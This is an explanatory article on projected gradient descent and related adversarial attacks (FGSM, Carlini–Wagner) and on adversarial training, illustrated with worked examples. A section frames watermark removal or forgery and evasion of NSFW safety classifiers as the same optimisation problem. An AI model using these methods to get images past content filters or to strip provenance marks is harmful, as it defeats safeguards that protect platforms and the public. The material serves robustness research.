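# Projected gradient descent as the standard adversarial attack, and its use against image watermarks and safety classifiers

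## Why small changes to an image can mislead a neural network

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm that searches for a small, bounded change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong output. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example. PGD became the standard test of an image classifier's robustness after 2017. Researchers have since used it to attack two kinds of system that screen images in practice: detectors that read invisible watermarks and classifiers that flag unsafe images.

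The perturbation is often too faint for a person to notice, even when comparing the altered image with the original. The network may still give the altered image an unrelated label with high confidence.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, and the usual 8-bit format stores each value as an integer from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. The values, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, x. An image from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels and so 784 values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

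A classifier computes a score for each class from that vector and outputs the class with the highest score. Almost any change to the pixels shifts the scores slightly, but the label changes only when another class's score becomes the highest. An attacker can therefore track how pixel changes affect the scores long before the label changes.

Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong an answer is. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) describes the loss as a distance between the predicted output and the actual one. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

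Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the loss as L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to compute the gradient with respect to x. This gradient shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, which makes the network's answer worse. PGD repeats this step, and after each one it brings the image back within a fixed limit on how far it can differ from the original.

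### The two findings of 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make an accurate network assign an image to a class they chose. For an image x, this is the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that the network gives x + r the chosen label and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Finding the exact solution is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used an approximate search that weighs the size of r against the loss for the chosen label.

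The search succeeded on every sample Szegedy's team tried, in all the networks they studied. They altered a range of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value. The 2026 theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* credits Szegedy's team with the first empirical observation of the effect.

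A comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Two small networks trained on MNIST misclassified every image under adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square average). Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on about 5% of the images.

The team also found that a perturbation computed on one model can fool another, an effect called transfer. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on the first half had a weak effect on a network of the same design trained on the second half, producing a 5.9% error rate, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the team enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.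 An attacker who relies on transfer therefore needs a larger change than one with access to the target model.

The second finding came from computer security, where the models were spam and malware filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack on a filter that computes a continuous score for each input and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and tries to make its score as low as possible while staying within a set distance of the original. The attack follows the gradient of the score downhill and moves the sample back to the boundary whenever a step leaves the permitted region. Apart from details, this is PGD, which became the standard test in 2017.

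The main experiment tested filters that detect malicious PDF files from counts of structural keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since deleting content might corrupt the file. With each filter set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier.

They then tested an attacker who knew neither the trained filter nor its training data. The attacker collected 100 files, had the target label them, trained a copy on them and attacked the copy. Such a copy, which the attacker can differentiate, is called a surrogate model. The attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge, although the attacker still knew which features the filter used and what type of classifier it was.

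Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other filters. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls. The attack worked far better when they added a term that drew the sample towards typical harmless files, so the resistance had come from a weakness of the attack. Later researchers use the term "gradient masking" for a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust.

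### Why many tiny changes add up

To explain their result, Szegedy's team guessed that adversarial examples sit in pockets of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every ordinary image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that needs only a weighted sum.

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the score the most by increasing every value with a positive weight by ε and decreasing every value with a negative weight by ε. These changes raise the score by ε × m × n in total, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of values. If m stays the same, the same ε therefore shifts the score more in a larger image.

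Suppose a photograph has 150,528 values, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 8/255. Changing each value by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight moves the score by about 47. If the attacker changes each value by the same amount but picks the directions at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.12.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks respond to small input changes much as weighted sums do, because designers choose components that are close to linear, which makes them easy to train. To test this, they treated the network as linear around each image and took one step of the kind just described. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, a step the size of the last bit of an 8-bit pixel changed the label in their demonstration. On MNIST, steps of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits. A change of that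 size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. These results fit the linear account well, but they do not rule out other causes.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which describes the kind of attacker the model is meant to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

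*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, where the attacker accepts any wrong label, from targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The two are the same for a model with only two classes, because each input has only one wrong label.

Attacks are usually called white-box or black-box depending on what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, "black-box" for one with little or none, and "gray-box" for the range of cases in between. For attacks that follow gradients, a more practical distinction is whether the attacker can compute the target's gradients (white-box) or can at most see its outputs (black-box). A black-box attacker can query the target many times and learn from the outputs, or can build a surrogate model and hope that a perturbation made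 against it also works on the target.

Most robustness research assumes a white-box attacker, even where a real attacker would know less. Carlini and colleagues appeal to a principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold up against someone who knows how it works. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that white-box tests are practical because researchers publish the code of their defences and models. However, a successful white-box attack shows only that a weakness exists, not whether an outsider could exploit it in a product whose gradients they cannot access.

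The main limit on the attacker is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to the image. What ε limits depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

Papers on image classifiers often use an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, about 3% of the full range. A pixel value stored as 120 can then end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. The attacker can change every value in the image by this much at once. An ℓ2 budget is instead shared across all the values. In a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half the range, or all of them by about 2.3 levels each.

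Given a budget, the attacker looks for the change δ within it that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. That maximum usually can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so researchers run the best attack they have and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those, its robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. Another attack might succeed on some of the remaining 550, so 55% is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and the weaker the attack, the more the reported figure can overstate it.

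Norms are also a crude measure of how different two images look to people. Carlini and colleagues call threat models based on them "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They still defend using these threat models because they are precise, and because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter has no reason to keep changes within 8/255 if viewers will still recognise the picture after larger ones.

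### Watermark detectors and safety classifiers

An invisible watermark system hides a short message in an image. The message is a string of bits that might identify the model that generated the image or the user who requested it. A watermark encoder alters the image slightly to carry the message, and a watermark decoder recovers the bits, ideally even after someone has compressed or cropped the file. A watermark detector compares the decoded bits with the true message and counts the image as watermarked if the share that match, called the bitwise accuracy, is large enough. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HiDDeN as a pioneer of the design in which the encoder and decoder are neural networks trained together. Its training loss penalises both wrongly recovered bits and differences between the marked image and the original. Other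 systems insert the watermark while a model is generating the image. Google has its own watermarking system, SynthID. According to Cao and colleagues, China requires watermarks on AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act provides for machine-readable ones.

A safety classifier, or content filter, labels content as allowed or disallowed. Disallowed images may show nudity, violence or anything else a service's operator wants to keep out, and the operator may check uploads or the output of an image generator. The model computes a score for each image, and a threshold determines whether the image is allowed. A stricter threshold catches more unsafe images but also blocks more harmless ones. Carlini and colleagues list a detector of "not safe for work" images among the systems an attacker may wish to fool. They are more doubtful about altered road signs, the most popular example in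 the field, because few people stand to profit from confusing a self-driving car.

Safety classifiers and watermark detectors are both classifiers, since a watermark detector sorts images into marked and unmarked. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) made this point formally in *Fraternal Twins*, after noticing that watermarking and machine learning researchers had been inventing the same attacks and defences separately. Someone evading a classifier wants the smallest change t to an input x that makes the classifier assign x + t to the desired class. Removing a watermark is the same optimisation problem, where x is the marked image and the desired class is "no watermark". Forging a watermark reverses this, starting from an unmarked image and aiming for the class "watermark".

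Quiring and colleagues studied attackers who see only a detector's outputs, and many of the watermarks they considered used hand-built detection rules. A neural network decoder also has gradients. It produces a score for each bit, so an attacker can define a loss over all the bits and differentiate it with respect to the pixels, exactly as with a classifier's label.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared a model's response to a faint, well-aligned signal to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking data). A watermark uses this effect deliberately. To read the mark, the decoder has to respond to changes that viewers can't see, and an attacker's perturbation is a change of the same kind.

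One difference is that a watermark's owner can keep secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret as part of a defence if its holder can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A cryptographic key can be easy to replace, but a trained decoder's weights are hard to replace because a newly trained decoder may be unable to read the marks already in circulation. Keeping the decoder private still denies an attacker its gradients, so the attacker must learn from the detector's outputs, if any are available, or rely on a surrogate model.

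## How projected gradient descent builds a bounded perturbation

Written out in full, the white-box attacker's problem for an image x with correct label y is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The double bars stand for the chosen norm, ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is still an image. Mądry and colleagues call this the inner maximisation because they train robust networks by nesting it inside a minimisation over the weights.

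A neural network's loss can have many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, and PGD climbs towards one of them in small steps. It developed from an attack that takes a single step and needs less computation.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, computed at the original image. It has one entry for each pixel value. For small changes, the loss behaves almost like a weighted sum:

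L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term is fixed, and the rest is a weighted sum like the one in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, with the gradient's entries as the weights. An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the best change again follows the signs of the weights:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The size of gᵢ has no effect on δᵢ, so even a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves by the full ε. Moving it less would not let the others move more, because each pixel value has its own limit of ε.

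Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and used it against GoogLeNet and the MNIST networks. For logistic regression, a classifier that turns one weighted sum into a probability, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget increases the loss more than FGSM does. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s before an FGSM step with ε = 0.25, and 99% after it.

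Under an ℓ2 budget, all the pixel values share one allowance, so the attacker should spend more of it where the gradient is larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of products can't exceed the length of g times the length of δ, and it reaches that limit only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore the normalised gradient, scaled to the budget:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

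Suppose g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.10. The ℓ∞ step is (0.10, −0.10), with a predicted rise of 0.70. The ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.08), with a predicted rise of 0.50. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) derives both formulas in much the same way, although its ℓ2 derivation is for a change to a network's weights. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the one-step ℓ2 attack "Fast Gradient L2". Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes a variant that adds the raw gradient. This variant doesn't limit the change to any one pixel and can leave larger local differences in the image.

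FGSM measures the gradient at one point and then jumps to a corner of the permitted region, even though a real network's gradient changes along the way. For this reason, the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) discourage using FGSM for either attacks or defences.

### Smaller steps, with a new gradient each time

An obvious remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They mainly tested whether adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed, and many did.

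The method starts at the original image. Each step moves every pixel value by one level on the 0–255 scale in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε levels. The team ran ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. With ε set to 8, this gave 10 steps, two more than a pixel value needs to reach the limit.

They compared the attacks on Inception v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. On all 50,000 validation images, FGSM halved the network's accuracy even with a budget of 2 levels, and raising the budget to 32 levels barely lowered it further. The iterated attack fooled the network more often than FGSM at every budget below 48 levels, with finer changes that left the image's content intact. FGSM always changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, so at large budgets the noise obscures the picture.

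### Projection back into the budget

If a step carries the image outside the budget, projection moves it to the nearest point inside. The attacker always measures the budget from the original image, so the total change stays within the budget no matter how many steps the attack takes.

Under ℓ∞, projection clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For example, if ε = 0.10 and the steps so far have produced the change (0.12, 0.09), projection reduces the first entry to 0.10 and leaves the second unchanged, giving (0.10, 0.09).

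Under ℓ2, projection shrinks the whole change until its length equals ε. Suppose ε is 0.10. The change (0.12, 0.09) has length √(0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.15, so projection multiplies both entries by 0.10/0.15, giving (0.08, 0.06). The new change has length 0.10 and the same direction, whereas clipping under ℓ∞ usually alters the direction. Neither projection alters a change that is already within the budget.

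The attack must also keep the pixel values valid. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value of 250 could rise to 258, which an 8-bit file can't store, so the attack clips it to 255. Under ℓ∞, both limits are ranges for each pixel value, and clipping to both gives the nearest permitted image. Under ℓ2, an attacker can rescale the change and then clip. Clipping only moves pixel values closer to their originals, so the image stays within the budget, though it may no longer be the nearest permitted one.

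### The full algorithm and its name

PGD as Mądry's team used it adds a random start to the iterated attack. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the loss at the current point and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move a distance α, the step size, along the sign of the gradient (for ℓ∞) or the normalised gradient (for ℓ2).
4. Project the result back into the budget and clip it to valid pixel values.
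5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Writing xᵗ for the image after t steps, the ℓ∞ update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

followed by the clip to valid values. The random start matters because the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide. If it is exactly zero there, its sign is zero too, and an attack that starts from the original never moves. Different starting points can also lead to different peaks of the loss. According to *Adversarial Examples*, an earlier attack called RAND-FGSM had already added randomness to the one-step method, to get past networks whose gradients misled FGSM.

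The attack is called projected gradient descent although it raises the loss. Optimisation researchers usually state their problems as minimisation, and maximising L is the same as minimising −L, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as PGD on the negative loss. Cevher calls the name incorrect and uses "gradient ascent" instead.

Cevher also distinguishes steps along the raw gradient from the sign steps that practitioners prefer. The two methods coincide when a raw gradient step from the original image is so long that every entry of δ leaves the ℓ∞ budget, because the projection then clips each entry to ε or −ε and returns the FGSM step. Mądry's team chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set, since α is then the distance each pixel value moves, regardless of the gradient's size.

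### A worked example with two pixels

Consider an invented image with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the loss

L = x₁ − 10(x₂ − 0.42)²

The original image is (0.50, 0.40), where the loss L is 0.496, and the label flips once L exceeds 0.58. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10, x₁ can range from 0.40 to 0.60 and x₂ from 0.30 to 0.50. The loss rises steadily with x₁ and peaks at x₂ = 0.42, so the largest loss within the budget is 0.60, at (0.60, 0.42).

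The gradient is (1, −20(x₂ − 0.42)), which equals (1, 0.4) at the original image. Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both values by 0.10, to (0.60, 0.50). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.636 there. But x₂ has overshot its best value by 0.08, so the actual loss is 0.536 and the attack fails.

PGD with a step size of 0.04, started from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple, proceeds as follows:

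| Step | Before projection | After projection | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.496 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.44) | (0.54, 0.44) | 0.536 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.40) | (0.58, 0.40) | 0.576 |
| 3 | (0.62, 0.44) | (0.60, 0.44) | 0.596 |
| 4 | (0.64, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.596 |

After the first step, x₂ is above 0.42 and its gradient turns negative, so the second step brings it back down. On the third step, projection pulls x₁ back from 0.62 to 0.60, and the loss passes 0.58. From then on, x₁ stays at the edge of the budget, while x₂ alternates between 0.40 and 0.44 because a fixed step of 0.04 can't land on the best value, 0.42, from either point.

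The attack can start at a random point instead of the original image. From (0.45, 0.47), the same rule succeeds on the fourth step.

FGSM fails here because it ignores the relative sizes of the gradient entries. A single ℓ2 step of length 0.10 along the gradient reaches about (0.593, 0.437), where the loss is about 0.590, and flips the label. That point lies inside the ℓ∞ budget, so a one-step attack could have succeeded with a better direction.

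### Step size, number of steps and restarts

In the two-pixel example, a step size of 0.01 removes the jumping. The second value reaches 0.42 after two steps, and the attack eventually finds the true maximum. But the label doesn't flip until the ninth step, whereas it flips on the third with a step size of 0.04. Someone who stopped after five steps would wrongly conclude that the budget was too small for any attack to succeed.

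A step that is too long can make the attack oscillate. With a step size of 0.10, x₂ alternates between 0.50 and 0.40, and the loss alternates between 0.536 and 0.596. The attack then succeeds only if it stops after an even number of steps, unless the attacker keeps the best point found so far.

The number of steps times the step size must at least be large enough for a pixel value to reach the edge of the budget. After a random start, a value may have to cross from one edge to the other, a distance of 2ε. In their MNIST tests, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.01. A run of 40 steps can move a value by at most 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 between the edges. They also ran 100 steps, which is enough to cross that distance.

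More steps don't always make an attack stronger. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps and that the result depends heavily on the step size. They then designed a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

Because the loss can have separate peaks, the attacker restarts PGD from several random points and counts the attack as successful if any run changes the label. Extra restarts can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. They help little if every run stalls for the same reason, such as a gradient that is zero almost everywhere.

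Each step takes one forward pass, which computes the scores and the loss, and one backward pass, which uses backpropagation to compute the gradient for every pixel value at once. Estimating the same gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take about 150,000 forward passes for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. For 10,000 test images, FGSM needs 10,000 forward passes and 10,000 backward passes, while PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts needs up to 20 million of each. An attacker can reduce this number by stopping work on an image as soon as its label changes.

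### Choosing which loss to raise

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack lowers L(θ, x + δ, t), the loss for a chosen label t, so its update subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives one-step versions of both and describes the targeted one as a step of gradient descent, so the name PGD is literally correct for targeted attacks.

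Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced uninteresting errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, so a dog could be misclassified as an airplane. This attack made Inception v3 misclassify most images even with fairly small perturbations, although it did not explicitly lower the score of the correct class.

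Targeted and untargeted attacks both optimise a loss as a proxy for changing the label, but a better loss does not always mean a changed label. Cevher illustrates this with four classes, the first of which is correct. If the attack produces probabilities of (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), the label changes and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.71. If it produces (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), the loss is higher, at about 1.35, but the network still gives the correct label. Maximising cross-entropy alone would therefore favour the second outcome.

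A margin loss avoids this mismatch. It subtracts the correct class's score from the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. With Cevher's probabilities, the margin is 0.02 for the successful attack and −0.01 for the failed one.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD sets a limit on the size of the change to an image and searches for the most damaging change within that limit. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) instead searched for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen label, as Szegedy's team had done in 2013. They wanted a stronger test for defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried.

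Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where the first term measures the size of the change and f measures how far the network is from giving the target label. The function f is a margin loss: the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. It uses the logits, the scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. Once the target has the highest score, f stops at zero, and only the size of the change is left to reduce. An optional setting makes f continue until the target leads by a chosen amount, for an attacker who wants the network to be more confident in the wrong label.

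The constant c balances the two terms. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, because the first term kept the image too close to the original. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The attack therefore uses a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works, rerunning the optimization for each value it tries.

Carlini and Wagner kept pixel values valid without clipping by replacing each value with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. They also tried clipping after every step, which they called projected gradient descent even though their attack had no perturbation budget to project onto. With the best loss functions, the two methods produced perturbations of nearly the same size.

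The choice of loss mattered more. On MNIST, with the target class picked at random, attacks using cross-entropy or the logit margin always succeeded, but the average ℓ2 length of the change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit margin. Attacks using a margin computed on probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to gradients that are tiny near the original image and then grow rapidly. For one loss, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then far too large by the end.

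The ℓ∞ norm was also difficult to minimise by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest entry of δ. Shrinking that entry lets another grow, so the search oscillates. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% each time the attack kept every entry below it.

They compared this ℓ∞ attack with FGSM and the iterated sign attack from Kurakin's team. For a fair comparison, they searched for the smallest budget at which each sign attack reached the target label. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen target, counting only successful attempts, with the success rate in brackets. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes.

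| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterated sign attack | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.010 (99%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

Most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking repeated steps. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack was only slightly better than the iterated attack, and when the attacker could choose the easiest target class, the iterated attack found smaller changes (0.0078 compared with 0.0092). The Carlini–Wagner attack was also about ten times slower. It had a clearer advantage on ImageNet, where its changes were a little over half as large as those of the iterated attack.

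The changes were often so small that rounding pixel values to whole levels could undo them. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. When rounding broke an attack, they repaired the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

The two kinds of attack can produce different perturbations for the same image. In the two-pixel example, the smallest successful ℓ∞ change is just over 0.08, which takes x₁ past 0.58 and x₂ to 0.42. PGD moves x₁ by the full 0.10 because its objective doesn't reward a smaller change.

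An attack that finds the smallest change needed to fool the classifier on each image also gives robust accuracy at every budget from one run. Suppose it finds smallest changes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30 for four correctly classified images. The attack then fails on two of the four at a budget of 0.10, and on one at a budget of 0.20. With PGD, the evaluator has to run the attack again for each budget, but each run takes much less compute.

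An evaluator can also combine the two methods. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss as one of the attacks in their 2017 experiments.

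## The MIT experiments of 2017 that made PGD the standard test

By 2017, researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, most of them aimed at particular known attacks. Mądry and four colleagues at MIT instead defined what a robust network should achieve, then looked for a way to train one. They used PGD first to train the networks and then to measure their robustness.

### One problem for attacker and defender

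Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The MIT team let an attacker change each image before the loss is computed:

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

They call this a saddle-point problem because it combines a minimisation over one variable with a maximisation over another. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change, and the outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the damage from that change small. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

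The formula is attractive because a low enough value would guarantee robustness. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the network gives the correct class a probability above one half, so the label is right. If the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation budget is below 0.69, no permitted change can alter the label, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But PGD can miss the largest loss, so a network that withstands PGD isn't guaranteed to withstand every permitted change.

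Older methods such as FGSM are rougher ways of solving the same formula. Two earlier groups had also worked with a min-max problem, but they considered the inner part too hard to solve and, like FGSM, treated the loss as linear. Mądry and colleagues distrusted tests that relied on FGSM alone. One of the two groups had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, yet an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, leaving the classifier to guess.

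### Training on attacked images

Training a network on perturbed inputs computed against it during training is known as adversarial training. In the MIT version, each round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights, from a random starting point.
3. Replace the images with the perturbed ones and keep the correct labels.
4. Update the weights by the usual gradient step.

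During training, one random start per image is enough, because the image gets a new one each time it comes up. With the 7 PGD steps the team used on CIFAR-10, each weight update still takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. The team justified this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one perturbation maximises it, then the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation, so the weight update can ignore how the worst perturbation shifts.

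Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Many of their components have kinks. The ReLU, for example, has one at zero because it outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. PGD also finds only approximate, local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. Their experiments supported the method more directly, since the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

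An appendix to the paper also wrongly claims that when several perturbations tie for the maximum loss, stepping against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Its simplest form appears in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, lecture slides by their co-author Cevher. The example has a single weight w, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss wδ, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0 every δ ties, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. The update then moves w below zero, which raises the worst-case loss.

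In that example w = 0 was already the best weight, so no update could have helped. An update can help with a different loss, w₁δ + 0.5w₂, invented here for illustration. Both weights start at 0, where the worst-case loss is 0. The gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 0.5), and subtracting 0.1 times this gradient moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.05). The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises to 0.075. The average of the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 is (0, 0.5), and subtracting 0.1 times this average from the starting weights lowers the worst-case loss to −0.025. The correction that Latorre and colleagues propose also combines the gradients from several perturbations of the same image.

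The mistake has mattered less in practice than one might expect. On CIFAR-10 the corrected method gained robustness faster early in training, but Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still works better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common component that rescales values inside the network), though they have no theoretical explanation for this. The case for adversarial training rests mostly on experiments, because the theoretical results are mixed. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between attack and training may never converge, even for a linear classifier. Mianjy and Arora proved in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that the PGD attack inside the training loop converges, but only for two-layer networks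 and with a modified loss.

### 100,000 starting points per image

Both the training and the test depend on how well PGD solves the inner maximisation. To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the ℓ∞ budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

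The runs ended at many different peaks. The distance between two peaks was typically close to the distance between two random points within the budget, and the perturbations were at nearly 90° to each other. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction FGSM never takes.

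Yet for each image and network, the peaks that PGD reached had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. Running PGD once therefore usually works about as well as running it thousands of times. The losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

The same finding raises a problem for the use of Danskin's theorem. Cevher's slides cite similar measurements as evidence that the worst perturbation is typically not unique, and the appendix's claim can fail when there is more than one.

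### The conjecture of a universal first-order attack

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD finds, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network trained to withstand PGD withstands every first-order attack. They thought it reasonable to defend only against first-order attacks, since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses gradients. They compared this to the approach of modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

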